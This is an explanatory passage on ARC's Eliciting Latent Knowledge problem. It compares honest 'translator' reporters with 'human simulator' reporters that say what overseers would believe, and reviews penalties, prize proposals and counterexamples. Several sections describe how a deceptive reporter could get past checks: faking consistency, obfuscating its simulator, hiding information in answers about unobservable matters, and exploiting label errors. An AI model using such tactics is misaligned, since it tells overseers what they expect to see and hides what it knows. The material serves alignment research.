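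The theorem also requires the training strategy to be indifferent between robustly capable agents, those that are optimal on all the training distributions. The paper defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if it may output either of them "for all the developers know". Gradient descent could therefore be so biased towards honest agents that it always produced one, and the theorem would still apply if the developers had no way of knowing this. It would no longer apply if they could show that the bias exists. Penalties on the reporter's structure are an attempt to create such a bias. The paper's abstract omits the indifference condition when it states that no strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a strategy can get all its feedback from behaviour and still favour one agent, because the learning algorithm has its own biases.

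Even where the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that training *may* produce the evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability for this. The same reasoning works against almost any goal. For example, suppose an agent answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". If all the training data come from other years, this agent is also optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy may output it. Christiano and colleagues give this as an example of a counterexample they would not bother with, because they think any realistic regularizer would remove it.

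The simulator is more worrying than the banana agent because it resembles the process that produced the labels. People made the labels by looking at videos and judging them, so a model of people doing this is, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". The banana agent doesn't correspond to any such process. This difference is not part of the theorem, which shows that trainers can't rule out the simulator by checking answers. How likely they are to get one depends on what networks tend to learn, which is partly a matter for experiment.

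The assumption most relevant to human concepts is that the agent and the developers share one set of variables. This sets aside ontology mismatch, so the translation map τ is not needed. The theorem therefore shows that simulators are possible even when translation is not a problem, but it does not help determine what "diamond" corresponds to in a predictor that represents the world in terms of fields.

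The theorem also covers evaluators that are not people, such as a set of automated tests that check a program on a thousand inputs but not on the one that makes it crash. An agent trained on the test results may learn to predict whether a program will pass the tests rather than whether it works. We can describe this failure completely by describing the tests, without a model of human thinking. The same is true for any evaluator with a blind spot, including another AI. ARC cares most about the case where the evaluators are people.

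### Errors in the labels

ARC's argument so far assumes that the labels are correct, in which case the two reporters have the same loss. If the labels contain even a few systematic errors, the simulator has a lower loss because it copies them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a learner begins by favouring the translator at odds of 1,000 to 1, and expects each label to match the right reporter's answer with probability 0.99. A correct label doesn't change the odds, because both reporters give the same answer. But a label that records a typical human mistake is 99 times as likely under the simulator as under the translator. After one such label, the odds fall to about 10 to 1 in favour of the translator. After two, they are about 10 to 1 in favour of the simulator, and adding more correct labels would not reverse this.

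Yudkowsky raised this worry before ELK, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016). He imagined training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person sets objects in front of the AI's camera, and a second person, User2, presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry. The trainers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but the labels come from User2's judgement and her button presses. A causal chain runs from the strawberry through her eyes and her opinion to the button, and the strawberry affects the labels only through this chain. Concepts further along it therefore fit the labels at least as well as "strawberry" does, and they fit better if anything goes wrong on the way.

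In Yudkowsky's example, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. To a simple learner, this label is noise. But an AI that knows about the peel and knows that people slip on peels can predict the mistake, and will fit the data better if it does. So whether an error is learnable, in the sense of Theorem 5.1, depends on how much the agent understands about the people who label its data, and a more capable agent will find more of their errors learnable. Yudkowsky warned that the problem might first appear only above a high threshold of intelligence, if the AI understood only strawberries during development and came to understand User2's psychology later.

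User2 never believed that the scarf was a strawberry, so neither a reporter that simulated her beliefs nor the translator would predict this label. The label does fit the concept "whatever makes somebody press the button", but an AI that had learned this concept could satisfy it by building a small robot to press the button. If label errors include slips like this one, a simulator of the whole labelling process fits the data best, and human belief is only one stage of that process.

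Yudkowsky considered several remedies. The AI could keep its plans very close to the training examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could ask its trainers which concept they meant, but it would have to ask in words. If it instead experimented by making a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, she would press the button and seem to confirm the wrong concept. Trainers might forbid the learned concept from depending on the AI's model of User2, but he feared that the AI would then use properties of the object so complicated that they amounted to a hidden model of her psychology. Even so, he thought machine learning might be able to solve the problem, and he proposed testing solutions on toy systems whose labelers make regular mistakes.

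Christiano and colleagues cite this essay and accept that errors favour the simulator, but they regard errors as the smaller problem. Even perfect labels would not favour one reporter over the other. A method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a small number of errors, as the odds of 1,000 to 1 do in the example above.

One remedy from Christiano and colleagues is to stop penalising answers merely for differing from what a person said. The trainers would compare the reporter's answer with an alternative, and penalise it only if a person found it unambiguously worse. An honest answer should then rarely be penalised. This works badly for forecasts, because if the diamond turns out to be safe, a forecast of 10% was not clearly worse than one of 90%. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the question only after the predictor has taken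 account of what the video actually showed.

Another approach is to train an AI critic to point out how people's judgement might be mistaken, so that they decline to label doubtful cases. With a billion labels and no tolerance for error, people would have to be wrong on fewer than one in a billion of the labels they did give. Christiano and colleagues think people can reach this level of confidence if someone raises objections.

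Trainers could also use fewer labels. A reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But a reporter that learned quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor might do so by reusing the predictor's model of people, which would favour the simulator. Finally, if a handful of labels determine which reporter training produces, trainers may be able to find them by measuring how strongly each example affects the reporter's answers in confusing cases. They could then recheck or discard those labels.

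These remedies could work, but they would only restore the tie. When people decline to label doubtful cases, they remove the mistakes that favour the simulator, but also many of the cases in which an observer would have been wrong, which are the only cases that could have favoured the translator. This moves the trainers from the conditions of Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 to those of Theorem 5.2.

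A more radical response does without labels. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, a method related to the scoring rules, which rewards an answer for helping to predict the answers of others. In the experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answered questions, and one of them was told to deceive. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. Training on the peer prediction scores, without correct answers, recovered most of the accuracy that training to deceive had destroyed. This suggests that a weak judge can sometimes reward truth that it couldn't have recognised itself. But the scores are still feedback on behaviour. If all the participants shared a blind spot, the scoring method would have it too, and Theorem 5.2 would apply to it as to any other evaluator.

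### From easy questions to hard ones

The failure is possible, but how likely it is depends on how models generalise from questions that people can answer to questions that they can't. Recent experiments give some reason for concern, though none directly demonstrates a human simulator.

Published successes may make elicitation methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are unrealistically easy, because no feature stands out more than truth, true and false examples are balanced, and the model always has a definite answer to give. For each property, they built datasets that lack it, then tested a range of standard methods, including some that train on easy questions and some that use no labels. No method did reliably well on any of the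 three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The first challenge is the closest to ELK, since "what a person would believe" could be a feature that stands out more than truth.

Other experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. The condition that feedback depends only on behaviour therefore doesn't apply to them, but somebody still has to choose their training examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on one simple factual task worked well on other simple ones but did poorly on harder factual tasks, with all five prompt formats tested.

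Poor transfer doesn't show that a probe has learned what people believe. One hard task involves counting within a list of five cities. Even probes trained on that task scored only about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the drop already appeared with three cities. The model may not have represented the answer clearly, which would leave little knowledge for the probe to find.

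*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides a closer parallel. It trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, and every probe was nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for five types of truth also worked well on one another's data. But a probe trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on these five types. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones more often than not. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them.

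So this model contains a direction that tracks truth across all these domains, but a probe with excellent results in one domain can still miss it. The further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant seems to make such a direction harder to find. In versions of the models without that training, probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the other types of truth. Adding more domains worked here because the experimenters knew which statements were true in each one, including the domains where the model was telling users something false. The owner of the vault doesn't have the correct answers for the plans that would fool everyone.

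## Separating the reporters by simplicity, speed and internal structure

If correct answers can't separate the two reporters, trainers could look at how a reporter produces its answers and add a regularizer, a penalty on some feature of the reporter itself. In Christiano and colleagues' algorithms, training minimises the question-answering loss plus a constant times this penalty. Since the two reporters have the same question-answering loss when the labels are perfect, training favours whichever has the smaller penalty.

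The penalties that ARC considered depend on a reporter's size, its running time or the parts of the predictor that it reads, not on how people think. If one of them worked, a trainer might be able to pick out the translator without any theory of human belief.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain the whole human Bayes net and a procedure for doing inference in it, while the translator only has to specify how to find each human concept in the predictor's net. The translator doesn't need to store how the concepts relate, because the predictor's calculations already reflect those relations. A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, might therefore favour the translator.

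The translator's advantage looks even larger if the reporter has to answer only one question, such as whether the room contains a diamond. The translator then needs only one concept, while the simulator still can't answer well without a model of the human. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because trainers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, but the translator's grows as the predictor's description becomes less like the human one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. This may be fairly easy if the predictor describes the room in terms of rigid bodies, but each step down to molecules, atoms or fields may add another layer to the translation. They admit that the example isn't realistic and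 that physics has a limited number of layers, but they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks.

In the Game of Life, the lengths of the simulator and the translator can be compared. The simulator needs `human_inference`, whose length comes mostly from the rules that people believe objects follow. The translator needs `convert_pattern`, the list of cell patterns. Christiano and colleagues assume that the rest of both programs is short. They argue that `convert_pattern` grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns, because it has to store every cell, while the rules about objects grow more slowly. People would describe a moving object made of a million cells much as they describe a glider, by its size, speed and direction.

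Suppose, in an invented example, that people know five types of object, each of which fits in a square of n cells. Storing which cells are alive takes one bit per cell, so the translation map needs 5n bits. The rules about objects take 1,000 bits, plus three numbers of log₂ n bits each for every type.

| Side of the square, in cells | Translation map, in bits | Human dynamics, in bits |
|---|---|---|
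| 4 | 80 | 1,060 |
| 14 | 980 | 1,114 |
| 15 | 1,125 | 1,117 |
| 32 | 5,120 | 1,150 |
| 256 | 327,680 | 1,240 |

The order reverses when the side reaches 15 cells. For smaller objects, the complexity penalty favours the translator. The objects in Christiano and colleagues' example have between 3 and 13 live cells, so on these figures the penalty would work in that example. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the order can reverse if the objects are large enough.

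The translation map doesn't have to grow this fast. A large pattern made of repeated parts has a description much shorter than a list of its cells. A translator could also store a few facts about an object and search the predictor's state for something that fits them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks. The reporter might store only the facts that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, then look for a configuration of quarks with these properties. It would need only enough facts to single out diamonds, whereas the simulator needs everything people know about them. But a function that reports what people believe about diamonds would also fit these facts, so the search needs a restriction that excludes human simulators, and it isn't clear that a simple one exists.

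### Computation time

The simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already inferred. One could therefore penalise reporters for the time they take. But a larger predictor is a problem here too, because if its net has 10 trillion nodes, the translator may have to do a little work on a great many of them.

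In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, so the work of human inference grows more slowly. Judging by their code, however, translation would become slower than simulation only for very large patterns. For each history of the grid, the translator checks one location, but the simulator goes through every history of objects in the human prior. If there are a million such histories, a pattern would need at least a million cells before translation took longer.

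A speed penalty has a better chance than a complexity penalty of favoring the translator over the human simulator, because inference in a realistic human net doesn't take a fixed amount of computation. Exact inference is infeasible, so the simulator approximates it, and the approximation improves with more computation. The translator starts from inference that the predictor has already done. A larger predictor does more of this inference, so the translator's advantage could grow with the predictor's size.

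For this to work, the training questions must be hard enough that the simulator needs a long time, but the translator must be able to answer them. An encrypted message doesn't help, since it could defeat both reporters. There must also be no other change to the simulator that saves as much time as switching to translation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a dataset that meets all these conditions, and they found this idea more hopeful than anything they had tried before.

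*Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical. A very strong penalty on time favours a lookup table, which stores the training answers and computes almost nothing. To prevent this, trainers have to penalise length as well, and the translator may be far longer than the simulator. (A comment on the essay points out that if speed means the depth of a circuit, a big table can be slower than a simple rule. The reply is that realistic tasks rarely have such simple rules.)

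For example, suppose the penalty is a program's length in bits plus a weight times the number of steps it takes. The translator has 5,000 bits and takes 10 steps, the simulator has 1,100 bits and takes 1,000 steps, and a table of a million yes-or-no labels has a million bits and takes one step. The translator then has the lowest penalty for any weight between about 4 and 110,000. If the translator has 2 million bits instead, no weight gives it the lowest penalty, because the table is both shorter and faster. With 10 million labels, the table grows to 10 million bits, and the translator again has the lowest penalty at weights between about 2,000 and 890,000. So the trainers would need more labels for a longer translator, and they would have to choose the weight without knowing the translator's length.

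The essay also warns that fast programs may generalise badly. For example, a program might learn to predict how spheres bounce around in a box. If spheres collide only with near neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the spheres start to mix. More varied training data would help here, but a reporter's trainers can't easily add the variety they need, because they can't label scenes that people don't understand.

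### Early and late stages of the prediction

The predictor computes the forecast video last, and the simulator depends on it. The translator can use variables that the predictor computes earlier. Trainers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself. ARC's algorithm combines these penalties by giving the reporter the inputs and random numbers that the predictor used, and measuring how long it takes to recompute whatever it needs.

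Suppose that in an hour-long forecast, a thief takes the diamond at minute 10 and leaves a screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips at minute 50. After following events to minute 10, the translator can answer that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to continue to minute 50 to determine whether people will notice.

However, what people will believe is sometimes clear before the truth is. A more careful thief tampers with the camera at minute 5, so well that nobody will ever notice, and decides at minute 30 whether to take the diamond. At minute 5 the diamond's fate is still undecided, but it is already clear that people will think it is safe. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is. It would answer at minute 5, well before the translator. In training, where people's beliefs are right, this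 shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy and may save time.

This reporter simulates a human but also looks for arguments that the diamond really is safe, so it must contain something like the translation map. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make most bad reporters take this form. People might then use imitative generalization to learn the translation map and the shortcuts separately, and drop the shortcuts when they wanted honest answers. The search would have to present both in a form people can use, which may take more resources than training a reporter directly.

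### Reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor's net are equal, so many changes to the net would turn its answers into gibberish. The simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with.

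This penalty measures how much information the reporter contains about its predictor. Suppose describing the predictor takes 10,000 bits. If a translator of 5,000 bits works with only 16 predictors, identifying the right one takes four more bits, so the translator and the predictor together take 5,004 bits. If a simulator of 1,100 bits works with 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ predictors, identifying the right one takes another 9,000 bits, for a total of 10,100. The penalty therefore favors the translator, even though it is much longer than the simulator.

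Now suppose the predictor takes only 2,000 bits to describe. A simulator could store a copy, compare the predictor with it, and answer nonsensically if they differ. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the penalty, and it takes 3,100 bits to describe, still fewer than the translator does. The comparison takes little time, because a few random spot checks before each answer are enough.

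A predictor with a short description can still have an enormous net. In the Game of Life, the same three rules govern every cell, however large the grid. A realistic predictor's description also has to specify the starting state of its world, including the people in it, so it can't be very short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the proposal, because a simulator captures how people answer questions just as well as a translator does. They don't consider the matter settled.

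### Consistency across inputs

A human simulator treats each scene separately, so comparing its answers across scenes could expose it. For instance, two scenes may involve nearly the same actions, but with the tampering obvious in only one. If a reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, people have reason to be suspicious of it.

Correlations between answers can also reveal a simulator. In the robbery example, the simulator gives a 25% probability to the diamond being safe and 25% to tampering, but only 0.5% to both. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be about 6%. They are strongly anticorrelated because either one is enough to explain the reassuring video. The translator gives 49% to tampering, 1% to a safe diamond and about 0.5% to both, which is what independence implies. A penalty on negative correlations in cases like this would favour the translator.

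A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by adjusting the simulator's answers. It looks for properties that people's reasoning would correlate in this way and shifts the probabilities in the other direction, without changing what it implies about the video. It must first determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a reassuring video. It could do this by running the predictor on many scenes, but that would be slow. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice the size of the human net might reveal the same mistakes. If the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human one, running the smaller model many times still takes relatively little compute. The adjusted answers could even look more consistent than the translator's.

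Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter can always find some way to satisfy the checks people can apply, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. But the reporter also has to do so with little computation. If trainers choose at random which scenes to compare, the reporter's answers must agree across exponentially many combinations. Complexity theorists have found that a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning several provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Similarly, telling the truth might take less computation than any other way of being consistent. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against this possibility "very far from watertight". The hope is only that faking consistency takes a lot of computation, which doesn't require truth to be nothing more than consistency.

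In practice, the trainers would use most of these penalties together, training many reporters with different combinations and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would then have to detect and report any given problem. This stops working if the trainers reward reporters for giving alarming answers or simply for disagreeing.

### The prize proposals and the random seed

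Most proposals ARC received in early 2022 were based on other differences between the reporters. One approach rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the simulator gives the same answer for all states that contain the same video.

The Alignment Research Center replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed for choosing its answers. After the year of burglaries, a person who saw the reassuring video put the probability that the diamond was safe at 0.67. The reporter could convert the predictor's state into a number from 0 to 99 by a meaningless rule and answer "yes" if the number is below 67. Otherwise it would say that a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera, and answer any further questions to fit that story.

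The reporter draws a story from the beliefs h(e(z)) and uses z only to decide which one. Every story fits the video and would seem possible to people, and over many states the stories come up about as often as people would expect. The answers vary with the predictor's state but are unrelated to what the predictor has computed about the diamond. So when a reporter gives different answers for two states with the same video, that isn't evidence that it translates. This reporter is only slightly more complex and slower than a human simulator, so if a simulator is much simpler and faster than a translator, this reporter is too.

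The largest group of prizewinning proposals rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could hide this information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. The better proposals limited the phrasing and required the answers to be consistent. In ARC's counterexample to these, the reporter encodes the information in its answers about matters that the observations leave open. An extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, because the reporter could vary its answers about this without contradicting anything else it says. The observations also often leave open whether someone has tampered with the camera. ARC still awarded these proposals prizes, because the counterexample requires the further pessimistic assumption that an efficient code of this kind exists.

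Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. For example, a thief might put up his screen in one second, then halve the time on each attempt until, on the tenth, it goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Trainers could penalise such jumps if they knew when the world had changed only a little, but a small change in the predictor's state can reflect a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change, and the translator's answer should then jump.

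Several people suggested limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it may need fewer variables to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true, as in the case of the careful thief. If trainers choose the variables in advance, those variables may not contain what the translator needs, because a predictor needn't store a given kind of fact in a fixed place. Another network could first compress the state, keeping enough information to answer the questions but not enough to reveal the video. But that network could run the human simulator itself and pass on only the conclusions, although ARC is unsure whether this is computationally feasible.

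Abram Demski's proposal tests the reporter with hypothetical questions. Trainers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later steps of the prediction, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter can pass this test by using a small part of the state as a signal. It simulates a person as usual when that part looks normal, but when the part has changed, it decodes the change as a description of the hypothetical case and gives the answers a person would give if told about it.

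The remaining prizewinners would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Translation may be the simplest method for the weakest predictor, and at each later step, slightly updating the translator may be easier than switching to simulation. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. For example, a predictor that tracks individual cells might also begin to track gliders. The new method may have little influence at first, but translating it requires an entirely new mapping, and a human simulator for that part may be shorter. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate human belief about the rest.

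### Relative size and human psychology

Most of these counterexamples assume that a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a translator. If it is, a bad reporter can include a few extra lines to use a random seed or recognise its own predictor and still be simpler and faster than a translator.

In the Game of Life table, the only thing about human psychology that matters to the penalties is how many bits people's model takes. If people had different beliefs about gliders that took the same number of bits to state, the order would reverse at the same point. The same holds for a reporter that predicts the results of automated tests, since it too has a fixed size that a long enough translation map will exceed. To know whether a penalty will work, trainers need to compare the translator's size with the other reporter's, which they can do without knowing how people get from evidence to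 belief. The translator's size may be harder to estimate, since it depends on the predictor's unfamiliar net.

Knowing more about human reasoning might not help much in any case. Some proposals tried to recognise a human simulator by what it contains, for example by training a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simulator could be obfuscated, or scrambled so that nobody can easily adapt it to another task. Obfuscation makes the simulator longer, but it can still be much shorter than the translator if it was much shorter originally.

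Some counterexamples don't fit this pattern. The counterexample to continuity depends on how the predictor stores its knowledge. The careful thief case depends on the predictor needing a lot of computation, which makes it worthwhile to stop early, but also on what a viewer would notice and when. A trainer trying to remove such cases from the data would need to know something about human inference.

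Two of the penalties also rely on people's judgement. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm counts a reporter as working with a given predictor if a person would find the reporter's answers plausible. In their consistency check, a person rates how implausible a pattern of answers is. Neither requires a theory of how people make these judgements, because real people make them. But a bad reporter can exploit people's mistakes, so showing that the checks are reliable would require knowing what those mistakes are.

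ARC has not shown that human simulators are simple and fast. It accepts that a simulator of the best-informed people, with all the help that AI systems can give them, might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or might answer every question correctly. To rely on this, trainers would have to show that the extra complexity matters for predicting the training labels, since a simulator can leave out any part of the labelling process that never changes a label.

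## What remains of the problem if human simulators are ruled out

Calling the human simulator the irreducible core of ELK means claiming that nobody can solve ELK without excluding human simulators, that excluding them would be enough to solve it, and that the problem doesn't break into easier parts. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

The claim that trainers must exclude human simulators is the easiest to defend. When a screen hides the theft, a human simulator gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a simple question even though the predictor has worked out the right one, and a solution to ELK has to prevent this. A simulator of people so well informed that they are never wrong about anything the owner asks would be a harmless exception. Training also needn't produce an honest reporter directly if people can extract a translation map from a bad one, but the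 owner would still have to act on the map's answers rather than a simulator's.

### ARC's estimates of the remaining difficulty

Christiano and colleagues' statements about where the difficulty lies are hard to combine. They first thought the "hard core" was finding a loss function that prefers the translator, but came to doubt this because several of their techniques seemed able to deal with the simplest version of the simulator. More elaborate reporters still defeated those techniques. What remained might be many technical problems with particular approaches rather than one fundamental difficulty. If there is a fundamental difficulty, they add, nobody has yet found a counterexample that captures it cleanly.

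In an appendix, however, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses Yudkowsky's essay about the strawberry and calls the human simulator the central difficulty for both ELK and ontology identification. A footnote describes the hardest part of the problem as finding any question at all to which direct translation is the answer. These statements are consistent if "central" means that most methods fail because of simulators, which is a weaker claim than that nothing would remain of the problem without them.

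They also divide ELK into two difficulties. One is ontology identification, which they limit to predictors that do inference in a probabilistic model corresponding in some way to the human one. The other is learned optimization, where the trained model itself performs optimization. They were very uncertain whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

Even by the higher figure, half of the difficulty lies outside ontology identification, the case that takes up almost all of the report. But these figures are guesses, and Christiano and colleagues say they can't judge the rest of the problem well until they understand ontology identification better. The figures also don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from simulators, because simulators appear in learned optimization too.

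Christiano and colleagues describe the two difficulties as more like genres of counterexample than separate problems. On their account, ELK has parts, but nobody knows how to separate them cleanly. They are sceptical of research that assumes one difficulty is solved in order to study the other, because they think important difficulties could be left out of both.

Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divides the problem differently. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the goal of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will actually stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. A method that did only this would be useful to the owner even if it couldn't answer any other question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists such a tool as an optional ingredient of a larger programme, separate from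 a mathematically defined function that scores how good an outcome is. So ARC came to treat detecting tampering as something it could pursue separately, though this doesn't show that it is easy.

### Learned optimization

Any predictor that does inference in a Bayes net performs a kind of optimization. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with the narrower case where optimization inside the predictor produces something with latent knowledge of its own.

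In the main example, the predictor identifies what kinds of objects a scene contains, then trains a special-purpose model to simulate quickly how those objects interact. If the vault releases a swarm of small robots, the predictor trains a small Bayes net to forecast their movements. If a scene has a fire and no robots, it trains a different net to forecast how the fire will spread. In the first net, variable 12 might record whether the robots have lifted the diamond, while in the second it might record the temperature of a cable.

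A reporter has to store a procedure that finds the right variables in each new net, because a fact such as "variable 12 is about the diamond" is true of only one net. This means it has to solve a small ELK problem for every input. That may not take much extra computation, since the predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input.

Making the reporter solve the small problem properly is harder. The simplest procedure would be to train an inner reporter to give the answers that people would give. This is the baseline strategy again, and it can produce a human simulator for the inner net. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that works this way the meta-human-simulator. Researchers may have found a regularizer that favours translation, but minimizing the training loss doesn't push the reporter to apply that regularizer again when it trains the inner one.

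ARC suggests three ways to deal with the inner learner. The reporter could learn to locate it and point it out to people, who would then apply ELK to it themselves. Trainers could ask for a certificate with each answer, such as evidence that the answer comes from the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well. Or they could do nothing special and hope that the outer penalty also shapes the inner reporter. For instance, a penalty for using late stages of the predictor's computation might lead the inner reporter to use early stages of the inner computation. ARC doesn't find this particularly plausible for any penalty it has considered.

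In a second example, the predictor uses a model of the world to plan. It might have a scratchpad and choose which calculations to do there so as to get a low loss. If it also chooses its answers to questions this way, it can fail without simulating anyone. A powerful enough predictor can probably detect when an input couldn't have come up in training. In that case its answer doesn't affect the training loss, and Christiano and colleagues think the predictor may well behave pathologically. Its answer might then be neither true nor what a person would believe.

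The meta-human-simulator makes simulators seem more central to ELK, but the planning model is a way for ELK to fail without them. It is unclear which matters more. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that learned optimization will be straightforward once someone solves ontology identification, but also plausible that learned optimization contains most of the difficulty. They suggest in a footnote that their existing techniques may be quite close to solving ontology identification, which would fit the 5% estimate.

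### Gerrymandered interpretations

Even without learned optimization, a reporter can be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with simulating people. The human simulator's h(e(z)) and the translator's τ(z) are both functions from the predictor's internal state to values of the human variables, so the human simulator has the same form as a translator but uses the wrong function. Requiring a reporter to translate therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies which function is correct.

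In an invented example, a predictor has three variables. D is true if the diamond is on the pedestal. W is true if something at least as heavy as the diamond is on the pedestal. S is true if an undetectable screen is showing the camera a recording of the diamond. W is true whenever D is, so there are six possible states. The owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and has correct labels only for the three states without a screen.

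| State | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator | Weight reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, diamond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No screen, lump of lead | no | no | no | no |
| No screen, empty pedestal | no | no | no | no |
| Screen, diamond | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Screen, lump of lead | none | no | yes | yes |
| Screen, empty pedestal | none | no | yes | no |

The weight reporter checks for the diamond when there is no screen, and for anything heavy when there is one. It isn't a human simulator, because if a thief leaves the pedestal empty behind the screen, it reports the theft even though no viewer could detect it. But it misses the theft if the thief leaves a lump of lead there. Its interpretation of "the diamond is on the pedestal" is gerrymandered, meaning that it groups unrelated states under one sentence.

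The labels leave three answers open, so 2³ = 8 maps fit them. Excluding the human simulator leaves seven, of which six are wrong. Some of these six are less dangerous than others. The map that gives "no" whenever there is a screen would only cause false alarms, which the owner might welcome. With 20 unlabelled states, more than a million maps would fit, and excluding the simulator would remove only one of them.

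This count exaggerates the problem, because no learning method treats all these maps as equally likely. In this example, a penalty on rule length would favour the translator, whose rule is D. The simulator's rule is "D or S", and the weight reporter's is "D, or both S and W".

But the predictor may not have a variable for D. Suppose it instead stores V, which is true exactly when the weight reporter would answer "yes", and X, which is true when something heavy other than the diamond is behind a screen. It still has all the information, because D is equivalent to "V and not X". Now the weight reporter has the shortest rule, V, and the translator needs two variables. Nelson Goodman made the same point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he showed that which hypothesis is simplest depends on which words one starts with. His example was an invented word, "grue", which applies to green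 things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

In logic, an interpretation assigns things to the words of a language, and a model of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true. When trainers reward a reporter only for matching a teacher's answers, they are in effect searching for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes those answers true. Such interpretations are easy to find, because by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, and the usual proof builds one out of the symbols in the sentences.

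A reporter could similarly work out what the teacher would say, then choose an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes this true. When the screen hides an empty pedestal, the teacher would say that the diamond is there, so the reporter takes the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal" to mean S. When there is no screen, it takes the sentence to mean D. In each state it correctly reports the value of one of the predictor's variables, but gives the same answers as the human simulator. Trainers could require a single interpretation for all states, but "D or S" meets that requirement and produces the same answers.

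Honest translation therefore isn't enough if the reporter can choose what its words mean. Its answers have to be true under the intended interpretation, on which "diamond" means diamond. Christiano and colleagues raise a related worry about interpretability research, which tries to read a network's knowledge from its internal workings. In the hardest cases, identifying a human concept takes something more complex than the predictor itself, and a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

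### Quine, Putnam and Lewis on reference

*ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that relates ELK to ideas in philosophy, treats semantics, the ascription of meaning, as central to the problem. It discusses the "radical interpreter", a hypothetical being who knows everything needed to determine what a language means but doesn't yet understand the language. The essay cautions against making this being omniscient, because any account of meaning would then rest on assumptions about what reality consists of. It suggests instead imagining an ordinary agent who judges another's beliefs by comparing them with its own. Trainers are in much the same position as this agent, since they have no independent way to find out what happened in the vault.

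W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but would first have to translate "the same". If that phrase means "part of the same animal as", the answer fits the second translation too.

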